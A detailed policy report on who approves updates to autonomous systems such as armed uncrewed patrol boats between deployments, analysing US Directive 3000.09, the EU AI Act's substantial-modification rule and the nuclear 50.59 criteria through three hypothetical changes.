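# Authorising updates to autonomous systems between deployments

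## What is approved when an autonomous system is changed between deployments

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without a human directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, survey aircraft, naval patrol boats and software agents that work through a queue of tasks overnight. Each bounded period of operation, such as a patrol, flight, shift or mission, is a deployment. Owners and makers often change a system between deployments, for example by redrawing an area on a map, altering a rule or replacing a trained model. Any such change is an update, and somebody has to allow it. Armed forces, vehicle makers and software companies differ a good deal over who that should be and what they should check first.

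The person approving an update compares it with the baseline, the exact version of the system that was last tested and approved as a whole. Hardly anyone repeats all of that testing for each update, so the approver has to judge whether the old evidence still covers the new version, and which extra tests would fill the gap.

Most variation in a system's behaviour while it runs is not change in this sense. A boat that steers round a squall is running the same software as before. But if a model adjusts itself at sea, the boat comes home running a version that nobody has examined and that was in use before anyone could have examined it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of a change that would send a US weapon back through testing. However, when a system alters itself in mid-patrol, there is no point at which to retest it before the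 altered version is in use. The obvious remedy is to freeze the model during the patrol, record the sensor data, and have engineers retrain the model ashore. Whatever is learned from the patrol can then be approved or refused like any other update.

### Forty patrol boats

In an invented example, a fleet has forty uncrewed patrol boats. Each boat makes five patrols a week, so there are about 200 chances a week to load something new. Each boat carries a gun that defends it against drones. The gun can fire without anyone's go-ahead, but an operator ashore watches over a radio link and can stop any engagement.

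In US terms the boat is an autonomous weapon, even if a human can stop it. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...".

The navy that owns the fleet is considering three updates:

- Change A moves the patrol area along the coast, and with it the no-fire zone, inside which the gun must stay silent.
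- Change B alters one setting. At present a boat that loses its radio link holds fire. After the change it keeps defending itself.
- Change C installs a new version of the classifier, the trained model that labels what the sensors pick up. Engineers have retrained it to recognise a new drone.

The case for B is that an enemy who knows the boats hold fire without a link to their operator will jam the link first and then send the drones. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, describes the link to a human operator as the weakness that today's uncrewed boats, aircraft and ground robots share. Jamming, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it.

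### What an update can alter

Most updates change mission data and settings, such as routes, areas, thresholds and lists of known threats. The software reads these when it starts, so nobody has to rewrite any code. These updates are often harmless, but some settings determine what a vehicle does when things go wrong. Change B edits a setting of this kind on a vehicle with a gun. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot whose ground-vehicle version also runs boats, has several such settings. ArduPilot's *Failsafes* describes a single number, FS_ACTION, that determines what the vehicle does once the radio link has been gone for a set time. A value of 1 sends it home, and a value of 2 makes it hold. For multirotor aircraft that lose contact with the ground station, the options in ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* range from landing immediately to doing nothing, and the default wait is five seconds.

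The same value can also mean different things on different vehicles. On ArduPilot's user forum, a boat owner asked in *Can anyone confirm what the expected behavior is with rover?* what the boat would do after an automatic return. The documentation listed "loiter/circle", which the owner pointed out are two very different things, and anyone approving that setting for a boat would have needed to know what it would do.

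Some of the same files hold limits, such as no-fire zones for an armed boat or altitude ceilings for an aircraft. The software treats a no-fire zone as another set of coordinates, so a wrong digit may not trigger an error message. Change A could introduce a similar undetected error, because the patrol area and the no-fire zone must be updated together. If the crew loads the new patrol area with the old no-fire zone, every boat will run normally, but a fishing harbour may be within range and outside any no-fire zone.

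Control logic is the set of rules or code that determines what the system does in each situation, including when settings conflict. In PX4, another open-source autopilot, a user can choose "return" for a lost manual control signal and "land" for a lost ground-station link. If both signals are lost, the vehicle lands, because under a rule given in PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* it takes the more severe action. Someone approving one setting therefore needs to know both the rule and the other setting to predict what the vehicle will do. PX4's developers provide a simulation in which users can try the combinations first.

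AI now writes some of this code. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (a secondary name for the Department of Defense), has been in force since 8 September 2026 and classes AI-generated code as unverified input. At a minimum, a human must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect security or safety. The rule depends on which function is changed, so even a one-line AI-generated edit to the logic that locks the gun would need human approval.

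Trained models are harder to inspect. The new classifier differs from the old one in a very large set of numbers, which no reviewer can read and compare like two versions of a rule. Finding out what change C does requires testing it on the new drone, the old drones and everything else the boats meet, because retraining can improve performance on one of these and damage it on another. The Department of War requires its components to define measurable benchmarks for each AI capability, verify them before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal, because a classifier that had begun to label gulls as drones would still pass a benchmark that measures only recognition of the new drone.

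Agents built on language models can also be updated by changing their instructions or permissions. Operators steer an agent with instructions in ordinary language and set permissions that determine which files it may open, which account it may spend from, and whether it may send a message or only draft one. Permissions resemble no-fire zones in that software outside the model can enforce them. Instructions control behaviour less tightly. Rewording one sentence can shift behaviour across thousands of tasks, and the person who reworded it may not be able to predict where. If the operator rents the model from a supplier, the supplier may replace the model while the instructions stay the same. Such agents are also being offered for military use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses what the company Scale AI calls agentic warfare, in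 which AI agents would plan and execute actions in many steps, and finds it unclear where such agents would fall in the Pentagon's categories.

Some updates install nothing on the vehicle itself. Bondar and Mande argue in the CSIS paper that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets is itself an autonomous weapon, whatever hardware it commands. On that view, a new version of a shore-side program that assigned targets to all forty boats would be a weapon update. That seems right, at least for approval, since the boats' behaviour would change just as much as if the new software had been loaded aboard.

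All these kinds of change describe where an engineer makes the edit, which is a poor predictor of its effects. Change B, for example, is made in the settings file but replaces a rule of behaviour.

### Operating states

A more useful description starts from the conditions a system can be in. An operating state, in the Department of Defense glossary, is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A state transition matrix records which states can follow which. For the patrol boats it might look like this, with rows for the present state and columns for the next:

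| From / to | Searching | Engaging | Holding fire | Returning home | Defending without link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | yes | yes | yes | only after B |
| Engaging | yes | – | yes | no | only after B |
| Holding fire | yes | no | – | yes | no |
| Returning home | yes | no | no | – | no |
| Defending without link | only after B | only after B | only after B | only after B | – |

The link is up in the first two states. A searching boat switches to engaging when the classifier flags a drone as attacking. It switches to holding fire when the operator orders it to, when the boat enters the no-fire zone or, currently, when the link drops. A boat that is holding fire must return to searching before it can shoot, and that requires a working link. The gun stays locked on the way home.

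Change B adds one state and six transitions to this table if the engineers who drew it up counted the radio link as part of the state. If they recorded only what the gun was doing, the table would not change, because the boat would still search, engage and hold fire as before. The word "vector" in the definition allows a state to combine several facts but does not require it. Two careful engineers could therefore describe the same edit differently, one as a new operating state and the other as a changed parameter, so whoever approves B should ask what the table counts as a state.

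The table also misses some changes in behaviour. Change A moves the line on the map at which a boat stops firing, and Change C may alter how often a boat passes from searching to engaging and what it shoots at, but neither changes the table. If a classifier mistakes gulls for drones, the boat still makes only permitted transitions.

### Five acts that go by the name of approval

People use "approval" for at least five different acts, and mistaking one for another causes problems. In the navy, change C involves all five. The officer who runs the flotilla requests the change because operators have seen a drone that the present classifier misses. Engineers release a build, vouching that it passed its technical tests and is the version they meant to produce. Safety specialists and lawyers certify that the changed weapon meets the safety rules and that its use would be lawful. Their tests will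 almost never bring the risk to zero, so someone with authority over the consequences has to accept the remaining risk, such as a known tendency to misidentify large birds in low light. Finally, a commander orders the crews to load the new classifier on particular boats before a particular patrol.

Each act calls for different knowledge. An engineer can show that the error rate is one in several thousand, but has no special standing to say that this rate is tolerable off a busy harbour. A commander knows how badly the boats need the update, but an order to load it does not make an untested classifier safe. When a maker's release note describes a version as approved, the approval normally covers only the second act. The approver, meaning the person whose decision permits an update to be loaded, is usually whoever accepts the remaining risk.

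In a small organisation one person may perform all five acts in an afternoon, which can be sensible for something like change A. Large organisations divide them among different people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up the fielding of weapons against drones, and the obstacles it targets show how the Pentagon divides the work. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists four: authority to operate a system and connect it to networks, which the department's AI and information chiefs are to handle; weapons safety review, which a joint task force is to coordinate; legal review; and access to radio spectrum, which has no counterpart among the five acts. According to the department, the memo does not change the existing rules on operational use. A unit could therefore have a system that had passed every review and still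 lack permission to use it. Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy, apparently of this same memo, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memo concerns whole systems rather than updates, but changing a system raises the same kinds of question.

The Department of War instruction also separates releasing software from accepting its risk. Developers are responsible for the code, including code that an AI tool wrote. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to mean that personnel could be held accountable if things go badly. For software that several parts of the department share, developers must supply evidence that identifies the residual risks, and separate authorizing officials rely on such evidence when they decide whether the software may run. Much of what those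 officials consider is cybersecurity. The navy could conclude from their authorisation that the new classifier is fit to run on a military network, but would learn little about how well it classifies gulls.

### In the loop and on the loop

The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe how closely a person takes part in a decision. Discussions of updates borrow them from the debate over weapons, where they refer to the decision to use force. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service matches the first term to the Department of Defense's category of semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its human-supervised weapons, and uses "out of the loop" for full autonomy. The match is loose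 because the Department treats supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. The patrol boats have a human on the loop.

How much control a human has over an autonomous system is partly a choice. The Just Security article gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Design and standing procedure thus limit the drone to less than it is capable of. If that limit depends on a setting or a procedure, a later update can remove it without adding any new capability.

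American doctrine points towards less direct human involvement. A Bloomberg News report, republished in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, covers an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates each action to systems in which AI initiates actions under human supervision.

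Both terms also apply to updates. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each change, while with a human on the loop, changes proceed unless a person objects. The arrangement for updates need not match the one for firing. A gun that fires only on command could receive new software automatically every night, while the patrol boats, whose guns fire unprompted, could receive only updates that a person has signed off.

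The number of decisions depends on what the signature covers. If a person had to approve what each boat carries before each patrol, the fleet's 200 patrols would require a decision about every fifty minutes, day and night. Approving change C once, for crews to install on forty boats, takes only one decision. The remaining work is to make sure that all forty boats received the same change.

The timing also differs from that of firing. An operator may have seconds to stop an engagement, whereas someone reviewing an update between patrols may have hours or days, and the crew can restore the earlier version if a fault appears. However, unlike a mistaken shot, which is one event, a faulty classifier installed on every boat goes out on 200 patrols a week until somebody notices the fault.

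With change B, the two decisions overlap. While the link is down, the operator ashore cannot stop the gun, so a boat that had a human on the loop no longer has anyone in or on the loop. The last people with any say over engagements during the outage are those who allowed the setting and those who sent the boat out with it.

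## Deciding whether a change falls outside the existing approval

Most updates do not need a new approval of the whole system, because the existing approval covers them. For the patrol boats, Directive 3000.09 contains the US rules for deciding which updates are covered. These rules apply only to weapons, so the owner of an unarmed survey boat could replace all its navigation software without consulting them.

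### The version in force

The 2023 version of the directive is very probably still in force, though an update is overdue. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new text revised the policy without radically changing it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered an update within 90 days and, as CSIS reports, a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026), an account of a congressional hearing on 16 September, still presents the 2023 directive as the current requirement.

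The revision may well loosen it. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the memorandum's aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego has written to the department warning against any revision that shortens testing, reduces safeguards or limits the human judgment commanders and operators can exercise.

Congress could make the existing review process harder to loosen. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would write that process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The provision largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The House committee's version only instructs the Pentagon to update its directive, the Arms Control Association notes. Defense Daily's *HASC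 Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that the two chambers are still working on a common text. If the Senate's wording survives, the Pentagon could no longer drop the review just by reissuing its directive.

### When a modified weapon needs senior review

Certain autonomous weapons need approval from three top Pentagon officials, called senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. Whether a modified weapon needs senior review depends on whether the original weapon went through it.

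For a weapon that has already been approved, the Department of Defense lists five things to compare: the algorithms, the intended missions, environments and targets, and the countermeasures expected from an enemy. The weapon needs a new review if any of these "substantially differ" from the approved version in a way that puts the weapon outside the scope of the approval. The scope matters more than the size of the difference. If officials approved a gun for use against small uncrewed aircraft in general, a new model of drone is probably within scope, but an approval that named two models would not cover a third.

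The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", and there are few precedents. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have been through the review. A programme office in doubt can ask the directive's working group, a panel of officials from across the department, whether its weapon needs the review.

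Other weapons are exempt. Paragraph 1.2.d of the directive lists four kinds:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations with people in them, or vehicles and vessels with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by striking materiel, meaning equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by striking only materiel;
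- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The patrol boats fall under the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, because an operator supervises the gun, which shoots only at drones and protects the boat that carries it. This finding should already be in writing, since the Pentagon requires its acquisition rules to provide for a record of every such finding, made before development and again before fielding. Anyone judging a later update should start from that record.

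An exempt weapon has no senior approval to compare a new version with, so the test is whether the new version still meets the conditions of the exemption. Commanders may not modify the weapon to operate outside those conditions without specific approval. Oddly, this means the navy could replace the boats' classifier with one built on entirely different principles without senior review, while a much smaller change to the algorithms of a previously reviewed weapon might require another review.

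### Why one setting may end the exemption

Change B edits a single setting to let the boats keep defending themselves after losing their radio link. On a close reading of the directive, the change also means the boats no longer qualify for their exemption.

The exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons. The Department of Defense defines these as weapons designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". Its definition of failure lists degraded communications and jamming as possible causes. Together, the definitions suggest that losing the link must not leave the gun in an engagement that nobody can end. The boats meet that condition now because they hold fire when the link drops, but after change B they would keep firing.

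A navy lawyer could answer that the definition concerns how the weapon is designed, and that the boats would still be designed for supervision even if jamming sometimes prevented it. A gun that shoots only at drones, over open water and for a minute or two, might also do no unacceptable damage before the link came back. The wording of the exemptions also supports the lawyer's position, since the one for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any weapon with an autonomous mode, but the one for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels does not explicitly exclude weapons with an unsupervised mode.

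These arguments are reasonable, but they apply better to an accidental loss of supervision than to change B. Under B, the navy would decide in advance to have the gun fire when nobody could stop it, and would expect an enemy to cause that situation. The better reading is that B needs senior review, though the Pentagon has published no ruling on a case like this.

The procedure is poorly suited to such a small edit. A modified weapon that loses its exemption needs one review before formal development and another before fielding, even though change B leaves almost nothing to develop. The directive has no shorter route for a ten-second change, apart from a waiver for urgent military need. Officials would still have real questions to settle before fielding, when they must verify that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, that somebody is monitoring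 for changes in the environment, the data and the way the weapon is used, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Nobody ashore can see what the gun is doing during an outage, so monitoring would have to rely on records retrieved from the boats later.

Approval of B would also affect later updates. The boats would no longer be exempt, so the navy would have to compare each new classifier with what the senior officials had approved. If the navy expected to retrain monthly, it would want the approval to state which kinds of retraining it covered.

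Changes A and C probably keep the gun within the exemption. The new classifier in C still picks out drones, and the operator can still stop the gun. C would fall outside the exemption if the engineers had also trained the classifier to recognise the people who launch the drones, because people are not materiel. Change A only moves the patrol area. But if the navy moved it so that the boats could guard an unstaffed oil platform, the gun would be defending an installation rather than a vessel, and the exemption covers only installations with personnel.

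Supervision can also weaken when the gun's software stays the same. Military Times reports that at the September hearing, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn questioned whether one person watching several AI systems can spot an error and intervene before harm occurs. If the navy cut the number of operators so that each watched ten boats instead of two, an operator might no longer be able to stop an engagement in time.

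### Testing a change that needs no senior review

An exempt weapon still has to be tested. Section 3 of the directive applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Once a weapon has completed its initial operational tests, every further change must be tested appropriately to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must also look for new operating states and test each new or revised state separately. A change to the state transition matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decides how extensive this testing must be.

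If the boats' table counts the radio link as part of the state, change B needs tests of how the boats behave while defending themselves without a link, and possibly a retest of the whole boat. If the table leaves the link out, a tester working from the table alone would find nothing new, so there is good reason to include it.

Change C adds no states or transitions, but it could still need extensive testing. The boats must still hold fire when ordered to, stay silent in the no-fire zone and keep the gun locked on the way home. It is less clear whether the classifier's ability to tell drones from gulls is itself a critical safety feature. The directive also does not explain what makes a state "revised". If the new classifier changes how often the boats start shooting, a careful tester could reasonably treat the engaging state as revised and test it again. Another rule requires the weapon's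 owner to watch for changes in the design or the environment that call for more testing, to remain confident that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements. Even change A could therefore require tests of the classifier, since the new patrol area may have more gulls and fishing boats.

Much of this depends on the test director's office, whose capacity is in doubt. According to the Arms Control Association, this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt.

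### Retraining

One criticism of the directive is that it does not define retraining, or even use the word. The closest passage requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The Pentagon evidently expected models to change and wanted the changes made quickly, but did not specify whether a retrained model counts as a different algorithm.

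The definition of "algorithm" affects when a weapon that has been through senior review might need another. Retraining usually leaves the model's code and structure alone and replaces the numbers inside it. If "algorithm" means the code, a navy could retrain the model every night for years without changing the approved algorithm. If it includes the numbers, every retraining raises the question of a new review.

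Neither reading gives a sensible result on its own, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on a trained model. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, made a related point at the hearing that Military Times covered. He said that relatively small changes in the inputs to statistical AI systems can produce substantially different outputs. The approver needs to know whether the retrained boat still behaves as the senior officials approved.

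Later texts do not settle when retraining counts as a substantial difference. The Congressional Research Service's view is that machine learning can make it necessary to test a weapon again, but this leaves open whether the weapon also needs another senior review. The benchmarks in the Department of War's September instruction would help to measure a retrained model, but the department's components define their own. The Senate bill would require weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Both would give an approver better evidence about a retrained model. Writing the present review process into law would not by itself settle whether retraining is a substantial difference.

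Hegseth's counter-drone memo uses another threshold. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the department's announcement, once a weapon has passed a safety review, the armed services will review the same configuration again for the same use only if "a material change creates a new risk". That wording at least focuses on a change's effects. But nearly every update produces a new configuration, so on a strict reading the limit on repeat reviews would apply to almost no updates. ExecutiveGov's summary of the rule omits the word "configuration", which would allow many more updates to rely on the earlier review. Both accounts describe the memo as first released, before the corrected copy that Vincent reported in November.

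### Legal review of a modification

The directive separately requires a legal review whenever the armed services intend to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. It sets no minimum size for the modification and makes no exception for weapons that are exempt from senior review, so all three changes to the boats could need a legal review if the navy counts new settings and map data as modifications. The reviews can be short. For counter-drone weapons, the department's target is generally ten days from when the lawyers have the information they need, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, but the fleet would make nearly 300 patrols in that time.

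Many other countries review weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which requires each member state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. Article 36 does not mention modifications, which leaves open when a changed weapon becomes a new one. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2006) extends the review to existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and to weapons that it modifies after they have passed a review.

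A practical way to apply this is to look at the facts the earlier legal opinion relied on. The same protocol requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. If the lawyers relied on the operator ashore to do that, they need to review their opinion, because change B removes that operator. For change C, they probably relied on test results for the old classifier. If the new one does at least as well under the same conditions, most of the opinion should still hold, but the lawyers need to see the results before anyone can say so.

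### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to the boats. It does apply to many civilian systems it classes as high-risk, such as an agent that ranks job applicants overnight. The maker of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, before selling the system or putting it into service.

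Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the maker did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Suppose the maker retrains the ranking agent on new applications and it becomes less accurate for older applicants. If the original assessment did not provide for that retraining, the maker probably has to repeat it. Extending the agent from ranking applicants to choosing employees for promotion could also count as a substantial modification, even if the agent's accuracy did not change.

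The Act deals with learning more directly than Directive 3000.09 does. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the maker determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. The maker therefore has to think about retraining before the first assessment, when it may know least about what the system will need.

These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the ranking agent, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Systems in use before the duties begin generally come under them only if their design later changes significantly, so an update may make an older system subject to them.

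### Eight criteria from nuclear power

Nuclear plants have had to sort changes in this way for decades, and the US rule for them is more specific than the directive or the AI Act. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of a reactor may change the plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first, provided that the change does not alter the technical specifications in its licence and does not meet any of eight criteria. Meeting even one means that the operator needs a licence amendment. The criteria refer to the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents that its designers considered. They can be carried over loosely to the patrol boats:

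| The change would cause, at the reactor | A comparable effect on the patrol boats |
|---|---|
| More than a minimal increase in how often a known type of accident occurs | The gun fires at gulls more often |
| More than a minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions | The gun lock fails more often |
| More than a minimal increase in the consequences of a known type of accident | A mistaken burst lasts longer and reaches further |
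| More than a minimal increase in the consequences of a safety equipment malfunction | A failed lock leaves the gun live near a harbour |
| The possibility of a new type of accident | The gun fires at a wrong target when nobody can stop it |
| The possibility that safety equipment malfunctions with a new result | A lost link leaves the gun firing, where it used to silence it |
| A breach or alteration of a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | The no-fire zone shrinks |
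| A departure from the method of analysis in the safety report | The navy judges the classifier with a different simulator |

Change B fails both criteria on new possibilities because its setting adds a new result when the link is lost, so no one has to argue about whether a single setting is a substantial difference. The outcome for Change C depends on the test figures, and "more than minimal" leaves some room for argument. The criterion on methods of analysis is easy to overlook, but it matters because if the engineers changed the classifier and the simulator together, a better score might come entirely from the simulator.

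The nuclear rule requires engineers to have already listed the accidents that matter and to be able to trace how a change affects each one. This requirement suits a trained model less well, because a retrained classifier may fail in a way that nobody listed and that only tests can reveal.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a boat waits two seconds without a signal before it treats the radio link as lost. Crews complain that the gun stops firing during brief dropouts in heavy rain, so engineers lengthen the wait to five seconds, and later to fifteen seconds, then forty-five, then two minutes. Each step answers a real complaint, changes one number and adds no operating state. But together the steps introduce most of change B without anyone deciding to, because during the wait the gun can still fire and the operator cannot stop it. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers six kilometres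 in two minutes, so the boat could fight an entire action before it treated the link as lost.

The same thing can happen to a classifier. Suppose the approved version mistakes 1% of gulls for drones, and the navy treats a retraining as minor if it raises the error rate by no more than 10% relative to the previous version. If each monthly retraining raises the rate by 8%, every one passes. After twelve months the rate is about 2.5 times the original (1.08^12), and the boats mistake one gull in forty for a drone. If the navy had applied the same limit relative to the approved version, the second retraining would have failed, because two increases of 8% compound to nearly 17%.

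The approver has to compare the baseline with the complete version that the boats will carry, including everything loaded since the baseline, because edits that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, one update might extend the gun's range from 1 kilometre to 1.5, which is safe in the old patrol area. Another might move the patrol area to within 1.2 kilometres of a harbour, which is safe with the old range. With both installed, the gun can reach the harbour.

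The existing rules differ on which version an updated system should be compared with. Directive 3000.09 is fairly clear about this for senior review. A reviewed weapon is compared with what the senior officials approved, however many updates ago that was, and an exempt weapon must meet the same conditions after every update. Its testing rules are weaker because they require that safety features "have not been degraded" without specifying the version to compare them with. A tester who always used the previous version could follow the rule and still miss a slow decline. The EU AI Act compares changes with the initial conformity assessment, which makes gradual drift harder to overlook.

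Under the nuclear rule, operators compare a change with the safety analysis report as updated, which includes earlier changes that passed the criteria, so the reference point moves over time. Fixed regulatory limits cap the total increase in risk, but the safety margin can still shrink considerably. NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has endorsed, generally treats an increase in the radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Seven changes that each use the full tenth would leave less than half of the original gap, even though each counts as minimal. Operators must send the commission a summary of these changes at least every two years, which gives someone outside the plant a chance to notice the trend.

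Hegseth's counter-drone memo could produce a similar drift across organisations. ExecutiveGov reports that when one service or agency has already cleared a component, configuration or test result, approvers must reuse that paperwork to speed up approvals for commanders facing the same threat. This saves much repeated work. But if the army clears a version because it is close enough to one the air force tested, and the navy then clears a third version because it is close enough to the army's, the navy may be relying on tests of a system quite unlike its own.

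A baseline guards against this only if it stays fixed until someone has tested and approved a complete newer version. However, the longer a fleet goes without a full test, the more often a harmless update will exceed the limit. The navy then has to pay for a new full test or stop adding changes. For the radio link, the baseline wait is still two seconds. The engineers' last request, to go from forty-five seconds to two minutes, should therefore reach the approver as a proposal to go from two seconds to two minutes.

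## Naming the approver in a military chain of command

No single official in the United States approves updates to autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 divides some of the authority among senior Pentagon officials, the armed services, the test director and the commanders who use the weapons. Separate rules on safety and cybersecurity allocate the rest. The navy would first have to work out whose consent it needed for each of the patrol boats' three changes.

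### Who holds which authority in the United States

In the senior review, the Department of Defense requires three officials to approve a weapon before formal development and three before fielding. The first three are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking US officer. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the other two must approve again. At either stage, any one of the three officials can stop a weapon by withholding approval.

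Few weapons seem to have got that far. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that the rules had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review, and by early 2023 the Pentagon would no longer comment on specific weapons. The breadth of the exemptions may be one reason. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the outlet that the word "defending" makes the exemption that covers the patrol boats very broad, because in enemy territory almost any weapon could count as defending the vehicle that carries it.

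The services decide most of what the exemptions cover. The secretaries of the military departments must have changes tested after the initial operational tests, arrange legal reviews and submit weapons for senior review when required. They must also certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do, which is easy to forget after an update. If change C makes the boats quicker to label a distant object as a drone, an operator trained on the old classifier may expect more time to intervene than they now have. In practice, most of this work falls to a programme office, the team that develops, buys and maintains a weapon.

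The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who decides how much testing a changed weapon needs, has no power under the directive to approve the update. The director approves test plans only for major programmes and others designated for oversight. Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) cites a Government Accountability Office finding that Hegseth cut the office's civilian jobs from 126 to 30 last year. The office now oversees 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track buying pathway.

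Someone also has to accept any safety risk that remains after testing. Military Standard 882E, which the directive applies to these weapons, requires engineers to grade each hazard by its severity and likelihood. Under the Pentagon's long-standing acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept medium and low risks, a more senior acquisition executive accepts serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high ones. A representative of the users must also agree to serious and high risks. An update's test results therefore partly determine who approves it. This is sensible, but the programme office usually does the grading, and an office in a hurry has a reason to grade a hazard as medium so that its own manager can accept the risk.

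Directive 3000.09 does not name anyone to accept cybersecurity risk. Authorizing officials do that under separate rules. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer monitors AI and cybersecurity in the weapons the directive covers, but only advises the defence secretary.

Combatant commanders, the four-star officers who run operations in a region such as the Pacific or in a field such as special operations, have less authority over updates than their rank suggests. They must use autonomous weapons consistently with the weapons' design, testing and approval, and they need the three officials' approval before making a modification that would take a weapon outside its exemption. The directive does not address whether commanders may freely modify a weapon within its exemption, but a commander who loaded an untested setting would struggle to show that the boats were still operating consistently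 with their testing. Commanders can request changes through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

### Who would decide changes A, B and C

Before any of these people can decide, the navy has to determine, at least initially, whether the senior review applies. A working group advises on such questions when a service, Special Operations Command or a defence agency requests it, but the directive gives regional commanders no way to ask the group directly. So the navy, which wants change B, would judge whether B needed approval from outside the navy.

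The navy could find some support for deciding that B remains exempt. The 2023 revision extended another exemption, for weapons that defend installations with people in them, to networked defences whose weapons are located away from those installations. Breaking Defense read this as allowing such a weapon to keep firing when the network fails and no human supervisor is on site. If the same reading applied to uncrewed vessels, B would stay within its exemption. The definition of operator supervision still counts against that conclusion, but two informed readers could disagree, and the directive does not require the navy to seek another opinion.

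The table takes the stricter reading of B. The entries on risk acceptance are the likeliest outcomes rather than fixed rules.

| | Change A: new patrol area | Change B: defending without a link | Change C: retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides whether senior review applies | Navy | Navy, preferably after asking the working group | Navy |
| Gives senior approval | Nobody | Three officials before development, three before fielding | Nobody, unless the targets now include people |
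| Tests the change | Navy | Navy, with extra tests if the test director requires them | Navy, with extra tests if the test director requires them |
| Reviews its legality | Navy lawyers, if map data counts as a modification | Navy lawyers and the Pentagon's General Counsel | Navy lawyers |
| Accepts the remaining safety risk | Programme manager | Senior acquisition official, with the users' agreement | Depends on how engineers grade the errors |
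| Accepts the cybersecurity risk | Existing authorisation probably holds | Existing authorisation probably holds | Authorizing official, if the new build alters the risk |
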